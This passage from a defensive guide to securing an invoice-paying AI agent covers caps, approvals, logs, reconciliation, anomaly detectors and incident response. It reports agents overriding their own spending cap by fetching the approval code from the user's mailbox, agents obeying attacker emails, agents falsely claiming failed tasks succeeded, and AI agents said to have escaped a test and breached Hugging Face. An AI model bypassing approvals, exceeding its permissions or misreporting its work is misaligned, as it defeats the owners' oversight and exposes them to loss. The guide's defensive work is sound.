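Meta says it disabled the tool and removed the faulty code on the day it discovered the attacks. But The Next Web reports that more users lost their accounts after the company announced a fix, and Android Authority reports that some developers claim Meta had only removed a button. Removing a button is a poor way to disable a function, because people can often still call the function directly.

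The invoice firm could make a similar mistake with its customer-service agent. Suppose the agent can't change a supplier's bank details but can update its phone number. A fraudster gets the agent to change the number, then a week later asks the firm to send payments to a new bank account. The clerk who calls to check the request reaches the fraudster. Contact details therefore need the same protection as bank details.

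### When an agent can approve its own request

A spending limit outside the model still fails if the agent can raise it. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a digital-currency wallet for agents from the company Circle. The wallet has a spending cap, and raising it requires a one-time code sent to the user's email.

The researchers, from Cornell Tech and Yale, gave an agent the wallet, access to the user's mailbox and a set of invoices that it could not pay in full under the cap. They ran the task repeatedly on ten models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Nine of the ten raised the cap in at least one run. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to, and instead paid up to the limit and reported the remaining invoices to the user.

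PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) gives the nine-in-ten figure, but the agents in those runs raised the cap to finish the job, not because anyone tricked them. The figure counts every model that raised the cap at least once, so it doesn't show how often each model did it. Rare behaviour of this kind is easy to miss. If a model raises the cap 5% of the time, a firm that tests it five times has a 77% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

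In a second experiment, the researchers added an email that encouraged the agent to raise the cap. This had no clear effect overall, though two models raised it less often because they treated the email as a probable attack and left the decision to the user. In a third experiment, the agent's only task was to summarise the inbox, and an attacker posing as the user emailed instructions to make a tiny payment. Qwen and DeepSeek models often raised the cap to send the money, while the GPT and Claude models mostly did not.

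Circle has since warned users not to give an agent access to the mailbox that receives the codes. Breckenridge and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because an agent with a browser may find a stored password and open the mailbox anyway. They also prove, more generally, that no approval procedure can be secure if every message between a person and the payment service passes through a computer that the agent controls. The computer can read everything the person receives, so it can work out and send the reply the person would have sent.

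The remedy is a separate device that the agent can't control, such as a phone. The device must either show the person something the agent can't read or accept a response the agent can't forge, and it needs a similarly protected link to the payment service. Ideally, the key that signs each approval never leaves the device, and the payment service can verify this. An employee who is tired of approving requests then can't give the agent the key, as they could give it access to a mailbox that receives approval codes.

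At the invoice firm, a manager could approve exceptions in a phone app connected to the payment service. The orchestrator would have no access to the phone or to any mailbox that can reset the app's login.

### What CERT-In's warning describes

Criminals have already stolen money by altering a payment system's records. On 20 November 2026, the Indian agency CERT-In warned in its public *Advisories* about unauthorised payments at platforms that pay vendors and partners, and at technology companies that support government payments. Attackers altered business records, or the records of who approves what, and then sent the money through the normal process. The payments could pass the usual checks because those checks relied on the altered records.

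The attackers misused business applications and approval procedures, and the notice does not name AI systems as the targets. Under a different heading, CERT-In reports the use of AI tools to find weaknesses and break into systems. It attributes this finding to "separate threat-hunting activities" and does not link the tools to the altered records. IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026) merged the two findings, reporting that criminals were using AI to manipulate payment workflows.

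Other notices from the agency do link AI tools to theft. The Hacker News quotes one about a financially motivated campaign in which these tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. Attackers therefore used AI in at least some thefts from Indian firms, but these notices are not evidence that anyone has hijacked a company's own payment agents.

CERT-In did not disclose how much the victims lost. India's cybercrime centre described the unauthorised transactions at banks and financial companies as "multi-crore" (tens of millions of rupees). CERT-In advises organisations to verify the underlying records and the authority for a payment as well as the request.

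### Choosing the limits

The payment service can combine several controls. The amounts and times below are examples for the invoice firm.

| Control | Example | What it limits | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | €10,000 unless a person approves more | A single large theft | Many smaller payments |
| Cap per day | €20,000 in total to new or changed accounts | A burst of payments to a thief's accounts | Overpayments to established suppliers |
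| Delay | No payment for two working days after a change of bank details | Fraud that depends on speed | A change that nobody examines during the delay |
| Call-back | Staff phone the supplier on a number the firm already had | Forged emails and altered records | A dishonest person at the supplier |
| Two-person approval | Two employees approve each change of account | One dishonest or mistaken employee | Two people who trust the same false record |
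| Reversible actions | Payments wait in a queue until 4 p.m. | Errors that someone notices the same day | Errors found after the money has gone |

The daily cap has to cover all new and changed accounts together. If each account had its own daily cap of €20,000, a thief with ten accounts could take €200,000 a day. A cap on each payment also needs the daily cap, because a thief can split one large payment into several small ones.

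Controls on new accounts will not stop a genuine supplier from charging too much. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, point out that identity checks will not catch a seller that has the right name and payment address, delivers the service and overcharges for it. Simple checks on amounts can help, because repeat charges and prices above the listed price made up 112 of the 141 scams (79%) recorded in *Agent Money Benchmark*. The payment service should refuse to pay the same invoice twice or to pay more than the amount on the approved order. It needs its own copies of the invoices and orders, because an intruder could alter the orchestrator's.

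Each payment proposal should also include its invoice and order numbers. Fortune (2026) describes a purchase by a shopping agent whose user had asked it only to find a shirt. The companies involved had records of the transaction, but none of the records linked the charge to the user's request. If the payment service stores these numbers with every payment, staff can later find out what each payment was for.

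A delay is useful only if somebody can object while it lasts. When a supplier's bank details change, the payment service should notify the supplier at the old email address and phone number. A real supplier that did not request the change then has two working days to object. The delay will annoy some suppliers with a good reason to switch banks quickly, but a manager can pay the most urgent of them after a call-back.

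The employee who makes the call should ask the supplier to read out the new account number instead of reading it to the supplier, because a busy person may agree to whatever they hear. A call from the supplier to the firm does not count as confirmation, even if the caller ID looks right. If the supplier's phone number changed recently, the employee should call the previous number or find another contact in an old contract.

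Making actions reversible takes little extra work if engineers plan for it early. An agent that closes a customer's account can mark it inactive, and conventional software can delete the record 30 days later. A refund can wait an hour before it goes out. Payments are harder to reverse, because a bank may not be able to recover money once it has reached another account. The 4 p.m. queue lets staff cancel a payment before it is sent. The firm can no longer pay instantly, but few suppliers expect it to.

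### Approval fatigue

Requiring a person to approve everything often works badly. Srivastava and Paul measured a median agent payment of $0.007 and calculated that one human review would cost about $1, or 143 times as much. A $1 review is trivial for a €2,500 invoice, but a clerk at the invoice firm who has approved 399 good requests is likely to approve the 400th without reading it properly.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that human oversight is not enough because people tend to accept what a computer suggests, known as automation bias, and suffer "prompt fatigue" when they work under time pressure. It advises against using agents that both read untrusted material and have access to critical systems, which goes further than most official guidance. The invoice agent fits that description unless other software limits what it can do.

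In the cases CERT-In describes from real businesses, attackers got payments approved through established procedures without immediately raising suspicion. But the agency doesn't report how many attempts approvers refused, so its warning can't show how often people catch a bad request. A firm needs to measure this for its own staff.

The firm can use harmless tests to measure how often staff catch bad payment requests. Each month, the payment service could add 20 false requests to the approval queue, such as one with a changed account and no call-back on file, and automatically cancel any that staff approve. If staff reject 14, they have caught 70%. That figure is rough because the sample is small, but it would be enough to show that the firm can't rely on approvals alone. Managers should tell staff about the tests and use the results to improve the approval screen or reduce the workload,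 because employees who fear punishment may start rejecting good invoices to be safe.

Adding a second approver can help less than expected, because that person may assume the first one checked. If each person misses 30% of bad requests, the pair misses only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) when their mistakes are independent, but close to 30% when the second person relies on the first. Giving them different jobs makes their mistakes more independent. For example, one can call the supplier while the other compares the invoice with the signed order.

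The firm should require human approval only for payments where a person's review is useful. Suppose its rules send staff only payments involving new accounts, changed bank details, amounts above €10,000 or mismatched orders, and that these make up 12 of its 400 payments a day. At five minutes each, the reviews take an hour in total, so clerks can read each request carefully. The other 388 payments go through under fixed limits.

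The approval screen should show the payee, account, amount and any recent change, taken directly from the payment service's records. The agent's explanation can appear below these details, clearly labeled, because a corrupted agent may write a convincing reason for a bad payment. If nobody responds to a request, the payment should wait.

### Working out the maximum loss

With a daily cap, a firm can calculate the most it could lose before it knows what kind of attack to expect:

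**maximum loss = daily cap × days until detection**

If the invoice firm limits payments to new or changed payees to €20,000 a day and takes three days to detect a theft, it can lose at most 3 × €20,000 = €60,000. If an attacker could redirect every payment, the firm could lose 3 × €1 million = €3 million, or 50 times as much.

| Situation | Calculation | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker can redirect every payment | 3 × €1 million | €3 million |
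| Cap on new and changed payees | 3 × €20,000 | €60,000 |
| Same cap, detection after ten days | 10 × €20,000 | €200,000 |
| Half the cap, detection after three days | 3 × €10,000 | €30,000 |

The formula assumes that payments stop as soon as the firm detects the theft. If staff need another day to find someone with authority to stop the payments, the formula should include that day too.

The firm also needs to define a day carefully. If the allowance resets at midnight, a theft that begins on the Friday evening of a long weekend and goes unnoticed until Tuesday morning can use five daily allowances, a total of €100,000. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly strike at weekends and on holidays. The firm could set the cap to zero on days when nobody is working, since few new suppliers need to be paid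 on a Sunday.

The €60,000 covers only money sent to new or changed accounts. An attacker working with an established supplier could try to overpay that supplier, so the checks against orders and earlier payments have to limit that loss separately. The figure also excludes anything above the cap that employees approve by mistake.

The payment service should remove an account's "new" label only after a successful call-back and a second person's approval. If the label instead expired after 30 days, a thief could add an account, wait a month and then avoid the cap.

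A lower cap reduces the possible loss but delays more legitimate payments. A cap of €20,000 a day lets the firm pay eight average invoices to new or changed payees. If it normally has three a day, the cap will seldom delay them. A new supplier's first bill for €30,000 would exceed the cap, and two managers would have to release that payment through the phone app. To choose a sensible cap, the firm can count how many legitimate payments from the past year each possible amount would have delayed.

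The €60,000 figure holds only if an intruder who controls the orchestrator cannot also raise the cap, reset the daily total or mark an account as established. These settings therefore belong in the payment service, under administrator accounts that do not work on the orchestrator. Raising the cap should require two people and a day's wait, but lowering it can take effect at once. Many firms can also ask their bank for a daily limit, which would still apply if an intruder took over the payment service. The invoice firm would have to set this limit above its normal €1 million, so it would do little against a small theft.

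Engineers should check that the cap works, because a setting can appear on a screen while no code enforces it. *Bounded Loops* reports a defect of this kind in its own software, where everything an operator could inspect looked correct. The paper recommends asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement. The invoice firm can try to send €20,001 to a new test account and confirm that the payment service refuses. It can then remove the rule from a test copy and try again. If the service still refuses the payment, something other than the rule is blocking it, and the firm does not yet know whether its cap works.

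## Noticing that operations have been corrupted

Even with a daily cap, the invoice firm's losses grow each day that a theft goes unnoticed. Noticing it can take a long time because the system often looks normal to the people who run it.

### Why a corrupted process looks healthy

Suppose a supplier's record contains a false account number. The agent matches the invoice to the order, the payment service sends €2,500 and the bank confirms the payment. The job finishes on time, no program reports an error, and the agent correctly reports that it processed the invoice, so only the supplier can tell that the money went to the wrong account.

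An agent's report can also be false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what agents told customers in 9,876 simulated conversations with what the database showed afterwards. When an airline or retail task failed, the agent claimed success nearly half the time. One airline agent announced a $686 refund that did not exist. In telecom, agents claimed success in only 3% of failed tasks. This may be because the simulated telecom customer could check the result, but Advani had only one such set of tasks and does not treat the link as proven.

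Coding agents have the same weakness. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents wrote about their own work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

Sometimes an agent accepts a false confirmation from another program. For *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers altered websites used by agents. One agent submitted a product return, received a forged success message and declared the job finished without checking the order's status. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, 82% of Claude Code's failed attempts and 71% of Codex's ended with a claim of completion. Telling agents which actions had failed reduced such claims only from 87.5% to 81.2% of failures.

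Most of these are ordinary mistakes, not attacks, but they make a "completed" status poor evidence that a payment was correct. In the failures that *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes, the faulty component always reported that it was working, and only wrong results or outside audits exposed the fault. *Bounded Loops* recommends determining completion with a check that the agent cannot write to, and measuring how often that check accepts bad work.

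### How long detection has taken

Detection times in recent incidents range from minutes to more than six weeks.

| Incident | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework | 3 minutes or less | Upload of each bad version to detection by a security company |
| durabletask | 28 minutes | First upload to a public warning |
| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | Upload to a report of the bad versions |
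| Mittwald | 8 days | Time the attackers went unnoticed |
| Drift | 12 days | First known theft to cancellation of the tokens |
| Copied Paperclip skills | 22 days | Malicious change to removal |
| Meta's support assistant | 44 days | Breach to discovery |

These times measure different things, so only the large differences between them are informative. Scanners that watch public registries detected the first two within half an hour, but nobody outside the invoice firm scans its supplier records or workflow definitions. At the full €20,000 a day, a 12-day theft would cost the firm €240,000, and a 44-day theft would cost €880,000.

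### Signs that point to each route

| Sign | Route it suggests | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A package version from an unexpected publisher | Bad update | The project's build pipeline broke |
| A connector that contacts a new outside address | Bad update | A documented new feature |
| A jump in matched invoices just after an update | Bad update | The old version rejected good invoices |
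| A memory note with no source | Poisoned data | The note is older than the rule about recording sources |
| Several "fraud" labels changed from one login | Poisoned data | A clerk closed a batch of investigations |
| A cluster of changed bank details | Poisoned data or hostile control | A bank merger gave many suppliers new account numbers |
| A workflow checksum that differs from the approved one | Hostile control | Someone made an emergency edit and forgot to record it |
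| A request for a credential when no task needs it | Hostile control | A program retried after a network failure |

Microsoft found the Mastra attack by noticing an unexpected publisher, but most signs are less clear. The invoice firm handles about six changes of bank details a month, so four in one afternoon justify calling each supplier before the next payment goes out. If all four came from one login, an hour after an unexplained edit to the workflow, an intruder becomes a much more likely explanation than a bank merger.

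Staff can also trace bad payments back to the first one and list everything that changed shortly before it. This works only if the firm recorded those changes.

### What to record, and where to keep it

For every invoice, the firm should record:

- the email and attachment as they arrived
- each document, supplier record and memory note the agent read, with its source and version
- the versions of the model, prompt, workflow definition and add-ons
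- each tool call, with the values the agent supplied and the result it got back
- the permissions in force and the rules the payment service applied
- any approval, with the approver's name and the time
- the bank's reference for the payment

Suppose a supplier complains that a payment never came. If the log records which version of the supplier record each payment used, an investigator can use the bank's reference to find the account that received the money, then the version that contained that account, then the person who changed it. The investigator can also list every other payment that used the same version. If the log names only the supplier, the investigator sees the current record, which may have changed since the payment.

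Action records matter more now that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models did so with problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

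*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes logging inside the agent software from logging at its boundary, such as at a gateway that tool calls pass through. Logging inside the software captures prompts and plans. Logging at the gateway captures less, but it doesn't depend on the orchestrator's own record of its actions. The invoice firm should do both and compare the two logs every day. It should immediately investigate any tool call that appears in the gateway log but not in the orchestrator's.

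The survey also warns that a detailed log may not contain enough evidence. A firm could store every word the agent produced and still not know which version of a supplier record the agent read.

*SoK* (2026), a study of the ways attackers can reach agents, recommends keeping logs on a separate machine, where new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed. Each entry can include a checksum of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its checksum no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, which shows where the tampering began. The orchestrator's login should let it add entries but not edit or delete them.

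An intruder on the orchestrator can still add false entries from then on, and the checksums will match. The payment service, the credential vault and the gateway should therefore each send their own records to the log machine, because someone who controls only the orchestrator can't make all of those records match the false entries.

Missing log entries weaken later checks. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) tested a monitor for attacks on energy forecasting. The monitor caught 78% of attacks with the full log, but only 67% when a quarter of the log was cut off.

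The firm should record alarms in the protected log as well, because someone could otherwise use a monitor to find failed runs and quietly drop them (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*). It should keep its logs for longer than its slowest check takes, which for a supplier's complaint may be several months. Because the logs contain suppliers' and customers' details, few people should be able to read them.

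### Comparing payments with outside records

A complete log shows what the system did, but not whether the money reached the right company. To check that, the firm needs to compare what the system did with independent records of what should have happened, a process called reconciliation.

| Outside record | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | Payments with no invoice, duplicates, wrong amounts | A payment to a false account that the supplier record also contains |
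| Supplier's confirmation | Payments that never reached the supplier | Overpayments that a dishonest supplier keeps quiet about |
| Record of goods received | Bills for goods that never arrived, or for too many | A diverted payment for a genuine delivery |

The firm needs all three records because each covers a gap that another leaves. Services involve no delivery to count, so for a cleaning contract, the building manager can confirm the work instead.

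The evidence has to reach the firm without passing through the orchestrator. If the orchestrator downloads the bank statement and hands it to the accounts team, an intruder can delete a line on the way. A supplier's complaint is no use if it goes to a mailbox where a corrupted agent can file it away. The invoice firm could arrange the daily comparison like this:

1. A small program on another machine downloads the statement directly from the bank, using a login that can only read.
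2. It matches each payment to an approved invoice by reference, account and amount.
3. It lists payments with no invoice, invoices that the orchestrator marked as paid but the bank did not pay, and payments whose account or amount differs.
4. Someone who does not administer the orchestrator investigates the list.

Comparing daily totals isn't enough to detect corrupted operations. A thief who diverts a €2,500 payment leaves the total unchanged, because the firm still pays out the amount it owes.

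Confirming payments with suppliers takes more work. If staff contact 30 of the 900 suppliers each working day, they need 30 working days to reach them all. On average, they would take about three weeks to reach a supplier whose payments are being diverted. At €5,000 a week, the firm would have lost roughly €15,000 by then. Asking only suppliers with a new account whether their first payment arrived takes much less work. With about six account changes a month, staff would make one or two calls a week and could discover the theft within days.

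### Planted invoices with known answers

If a check never raises an alarm, there may be nothing to detect, or the check may have stopped working. The firm can find out which by planting cases whose correct answers it already knows.

For example, a business could add five invented invoices from test suppliers to the queue each day. Some are correct, and the agent should propose payment. Others charge more than the order, repeat an earlier bill or give a different bank account, and the agent should refer them to staff. The correct answers stay on a machine that the orchestrator can't read. The payment service cancels any payment to a test supplier before it reaches the bank.

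Five planted cases a day are enough to find a serious fault. If the agent starts to mishandle one in five such invoices, the chance that at least one planted case goes wrong is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, on the first day, and over 95% by the third. For a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 1 invoice in 50, the firm would need 149 cases, as in a staged release, or 30 working days at this rate. Planted cases therefore work best for detecting large changes in behaviour quickly.

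Staff can also test the monitoring by planting corrupted records. If they plant 40 in a month and the checks flag 36, the checks catch about 90% of that kind of corruption. This is little evidence of how well they catch kinds that nobody thought to plant, and a backdoor that responds to one real supplier would not affect invoices from test suppliers. Staff should add new cases based on published incidents and the firm's own mistakes. They also have to keep the test suppliers out of the accounts and the training data.

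### What anomaly detectors catch

An anomaly detector compares each run of an agent with earlier runs and flags it if it is unusual. Firms have few confirmed examples of corruption, so detectors that learn only from normal runs are the most practical.

*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector on runs of a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant, using 16 measurements of each run, such as the number of steps and the time taken. The detector correctly classified 96% of the stock-market runs and 90% of the research runs as normal or abnormal. But 2,921 of the stock-market runs were abnormal and only 1,804 were normal, whereas in real operations most runs are normal. The researchers also counted any repeated use of a tool as abnormal, which made many cases easy to spot. The runs that the detector missed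 were mostly short and strayed slightly from the expected path.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detection system tested on a simulated procurement agent, which is a closer match to the invoice firm. The system uses gateway logs to learn which tools the agent normally calls, in what order and under what conditions. It then checks each new run for order first and conditions second. With GPT-OSS-120B, it caught 93% of abnormal runs, compared with 49% for the same model without the learned rules. In a test at a technology company, the system caught 132 of 140 planted abnormal sequences.

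Language models do much worse when asked only whether a task succeeded. When reviewers could read 10% of conversations, a simple word-based detector found 72% of the false claims of success in Advani's data, while the best language-model judge found 13%. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. Specific instructions help. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares each claim in a coding agent's report with the agent's records. It scored 93% on a combined measure of accuracy, about 13 points higher than the same model when it was given a general request to find false claims.

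Checking more of the log catches more unsafe runs but raises more false alarms. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a model that audited every action caught 81.5% of unsafe runs. When it audited only selected actions, it caught 72.8%, with half the false alarms and 69% less text to process.

| Study | Data | Caught | False alarms among normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|
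| Pathak and colleagues, trained on normal runs | Stock-market assistant | 96% | About 3% |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B | Simulated procurement agent | 93% | About 6% |
| *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, every action | Agent-safety tests | 81.5% | 11.8% |
| The same, selected actions | Agent-safety tests | 72.8% | 5.9% |
| *Detect, Repair and Audit* | Energy forecasting | 14 of 18 attacks | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
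| Naagarajan and Streif | Simulated customer service | About 63% | 10% |

The figures marked "about" for Liu and for Naagarajan and Streif, and the false-alarm figure for Pathak, are calculated from their published precision and other scores. The studies use different data and different definitions of abnormal, so readers can't use the table to rank the detectors. Naagarajan and Streif's detector reads the model's internal activity, which a firm that rents its model usually cannot see.

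Ordinary security logs from the orchestration server need monitoring too. In *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a standard security tool caught 16 of 51 anomalies in such logs, and the best language model caught 45. On 24 normal cases, the tool raised one false alarm and the model raised two.

All these detectors look for unusual behaviour, but an agent that reads a false account number behaves normally, calling the same tools in the same order as for any other invoice. A detector may notice an altered workflow or an agent following hidden instructions, but the firm needs outside records to find a payment that went to the wrong place.

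### Four false alarms a day

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when corruption is rare. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of good invoices, a lower rate than any in the table, the invoice firm would get about four false alarms a day from the 400 invoices it handles.

Suppose that 1 invoice in 10,000 is corrupted and the detector catches 90% of those. The firm handles 10,000 invoices in 25 working days, so in that time it can expect 0.9 real alarms and about 100 false ones. A clerk who investigates every alarm will find a corrupted invoice in under 1% of cases.

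The firm can improve this by checking only payments to new or changed payees, because a thief usually needs the money to go to a different account. If the firm makes three such payments a day, it makes 75 in the same 25 days.

| Over 25 working days | All payments | New or changed payees only |
|---|---|---|
| Payments checked | 10,000 | 75 |
| Corrupted payments | 1 | 1 |
| Real alarms, at 90% caught | 0.9 | 0.9 |
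| False alarms, at 1% | 100 | 0.74 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 55% |

The detector is as accurate as before, but it now checks payments among which corruption is more common. The calculation assumes that every corrupted payment goes to a new or changed payee. If only half do, the share of alarms that are real falls to about 38%, and the check misses the other half of corrupted payments, including overpayments to established suppliers.

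Published detectors would give the firm more work than this example suggests. With a 6% false-alarm rate, the firm would get 24 false alarms a day. With an 11.8% rate it would get 47, or nearly four hours of work at five minutes each. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that if 5% of runs failed, a quarter of their detector's alarms would be real at a 10% false-alarm rate, but if 1% of runs failed, only 6% of the alarms would be real.

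Filtering alarms before they reach a person can help. *ADR* (2026) describes a monitoring system in use at a large organisation, where two automatic stages decide which agent sessions analysts should see. Of the alarms that reached analysts, 34% were real problems, 49% were false, and 17% were real but harmless, mostly caused by the organisation's own security testers. The largest group of real problems was exposed credentials, which were fairly common there. A firm looking for something as rare as a diverted payment should therefore expect a lower share of its alarms to be real problems.

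The invoice firm makes only three payments a day to new or changed payees, and a clerk can check all three in 15 minutes, so it doesn't need a detector for them. The detector is more useful for the other 397. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to rank runs for human review, which lets the firm decide how much time to spend. A clerk who reads the ten most unusual runs each day, at five minutes each, needs 50 minutes regardless of how many alarms the detector would have raised.

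## Stopping the system, restoring clean operation and reporting

When a check turns up a payment that nobody can explain, the firm has to act before it knows the cause. The invoice firm should work in this order, though some steps can overlap if it has enough people:

1. Halt payments and other outgoing actions.
2. Copy the evidence.
3. Revoke credentials, working from outside the orchestrator.
4. Find the earliest time at which anything was wrong.
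5. Rebuild the software from known-good versions.
6. Restore workflow definitions, records and memory.
7. Review what the system did while it was corrupted.
8. Restart in stages.

According to Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, immediate containment takes minutes, classifying the incident takes longer, and establishing what the agent had already done takes longest.

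### Whether to halt everything

In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and base further actions on it. The firm can halt its agents completely, or only the actions it cannot undo, such as payments, outgoing emails and deletions. In the second case, the agent can still read and match invoices while its payment proposals wait.

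The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, suggests a partial halt when someone seems to be abusing an agent's tools. The firm would limit the agent to read-only tools and require approval for high-impact actions. Zenity's *AI Incident Response* recommends a wider halt if the incident involves shared credentials, connectors, saved memory or queued actions.

| What the invoice firm knows | What to halt | What can continue |
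|---|---|---|
| A reworded prompt makes the agent misread credit notes | Payments that involve credit notes | Everything else |
| One supplier's record contains a false account number | Payments to that supplier and to any recently changed account | Other payments, with closer checks |
| A malicious package ran, or a stranger logged in to the server | Everything on the orchestrator | Urgent invoices, by hand |
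| The cause is unknown | Everything on the orchestrator | Urgent invoices, by hand |

After a break-in, even an agent that can only read is a danger, because the intruder can use it to copy customer records.

The halt should take effect in the payment service, because an intruder who controls the orchestrator could restart an agent that was stopped there. Staff should also freeze the 4 p.m. payment queue and cancel scheduled retries. Otherwise the orchestrator may repeat the same bad requests as soon as it restarts.

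A needless halt costs the invoice firm little. If all €1 million of payments due that day were already late and suppliers charged 10% annual interest, a one-day delay would cost about €274 (€1 million × 0.10 ÷ 365). A thief could take €20,000 in the same day, even with the cap. Halting a customer-service agent is more disruptive, because customers notice within minutes.

A longer halt requires people who can do the work by hand. At ten minutes each, 400 invoices take about 67 hours, more than eight clerks can work in a day. But most invoices can wait a few days. If 1 in 10 is urgent, one clerk can handle those 40 in under seven hours. The clerk needs a bank login that doesn't depend on the orchestrator and a list of supplier accounts saved before the incident. Clerks who haven't matched an invoice by hand for two years will be slow, so the firm should have them practise on a real day's invoices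 a few times a year.

### Copying the evidence

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises making forensic copies before containing the incident. The Isle of Man centre puts stopping ongoing harm first. These recommendations conflict if the only way to stop the harm is to switch off the server. The invoice firm can stop payments at the payment service, which leaves the evidence on the orchestrator undisturbed.

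An engineer then takes a snapshot of the running server, including its working memory, and cuts its network connection. Switching off the power first would erase the working memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder's program. If customer data is leaving the server, the engineer should cut the connection before taking the snapshot.

The firm should also save the workflow definitions, the agent's notes and the raw text of the model's answers, since asking the model the same question again may produce a different answer.

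### Revoking every credential

Staff should use a clean device to revoke credentials, working through the vault and the administration pages of the bank, mailbox and order system. If they did this on the orchestrator, an intruder there could watch or block them. They should revoke the bank credential first if there is any sign that someone has reached the payment service.

Changing a password may not lock an intruder out, because tokens issued earlier can keep working. Staff also need to end open sessions, revoke tokens and remove any accounts the intruder created. They should then try each old credential and confirm that it fails.

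Attackers can keep their access if a firm misses even one credential when replacing them, as happened in the Trivy compromise that led to the LiteLLM attack in March 2026. According to Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, attackers stole a privileged access token in late February. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but overlooked some that still worked. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a related component to malicious code.

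Engineers should issue new credentials only to the rebuilt server. If they put new ones on the old server, the intruder may steal those too.

### LiteLLM's two recoveries

LiteLLM has published an unusually full record of its recovery from that attack, and of a second compromise seven months later.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Users learned of the malicious versions |
| By 27 March | LiteLLM had deleted or replaced affected keys, changed its maintainers' accounts, paused releases and brought in the investigators Mandiant; it also published checksums for the versions it had audited |
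| 30 March | LiteLLM released a clean version from a new build pipeline |
| 21 October | Attackers got LiteLLM's own release pipeline to build, sign and publish another malicious version; LiteLLM withdrew it the same day |
| 23 October | LiteLLM published the cause and replaced its signing key |
| 15 November | LiteLLM announced that it no longer signed releases with a stored key |

The first recovery took six days. LiteLLM paused new releases until it had confirmed its code was secure, which inconvenienced users but avoided rushing out a second bad version. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a new pipeline with isolated environments and stronger security checks.

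LiteLLM acknowledges that those improvements did not prevent the October attack. The malicious version had a genuine signature, so a firm that checked only the signature would have accepted it. A firm that waited three days before installing new versions would have avoided it, because LiteLLM had contained the incident by that evening.

Dropzone, a security company that uses LiteLLM, had established by 9:12 a.m. Pacific time on 24 March that it had run only unaffected versions, according to its *LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). Just over five hours later, it had checked further and begun replacing sensitive credentials as a precaution. A firm can check this quickly only if it has a record of which versions it ran.

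### Why a recent backup may be corrupted

Suppose staff at the invoice firm discover a diverted payment on Thursday evening. According to the logs, someone altered the workflow definition early on Tuesday, so the backups from Tuesday and Wednesday nights both contain the alteration. Staff would naturally restore Wednesday's backup, but restoring either one would allow the theft to resume while they believed they had solved the problem.

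Monday night's backup is the latest that could be clean. If the logs also contain an unexplained login from the week before, Monday's backup is suspect too. The firm should choose a backup made before the earliest sign of trouble, not just before the first bad payment. A false note in an agent's memory can be older still. If the agent saved it 40 days ago and the firm keeps backups for 30 days, every backup contains the note.

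An old backup may also contain the software flaw that let the intruder in, so engineers need to repair the flaw before they reconnect the server. The backup will lack any genuine changes to bank details made since Monday, so the firm might pay into a supplier's closed account. Staff should call the supplier to confirm each change before re-entering it.

### Rebuilding instead of cleaning

Removing an intruder's files from a server is risky because nobody can be sure of finding them all. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, faced this problem in July 2026, when AI agents broke into part of its production systems and stole credentials. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, they were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. The agents scattered code from a security exercise across the company's machines, and defenders struggled to tell it from malware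 designed to hide an intruder.

Hugging Face rebuilt any machine it had doubts about, which came to about a third of its infrastructure. It rebuilt them from clean images, which are ready-made copies of a machine's software.

The invoice firm has far fewer machines, so it can rebuild any server that ran a stranger's code. It should fetch each package by the checksum in a lock file that predates the incident.

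### What recovery involves for each route

| Route | What to replace or correct | What else may be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Bad package | Install an earlier approved version on a rebuilt machine | Every credential the package could read |
| Poisoned record | Correct it from an independent source | Notes, summaries, search indexes, pending payments and training examples that used it |
| Backdoored model | Switch to another model, or retrain from a clean starting point | Decisions the model made; any model trained on its answers |
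| Hostile control | Rebuild the server and restore approved workflows | Potentially all of the above |

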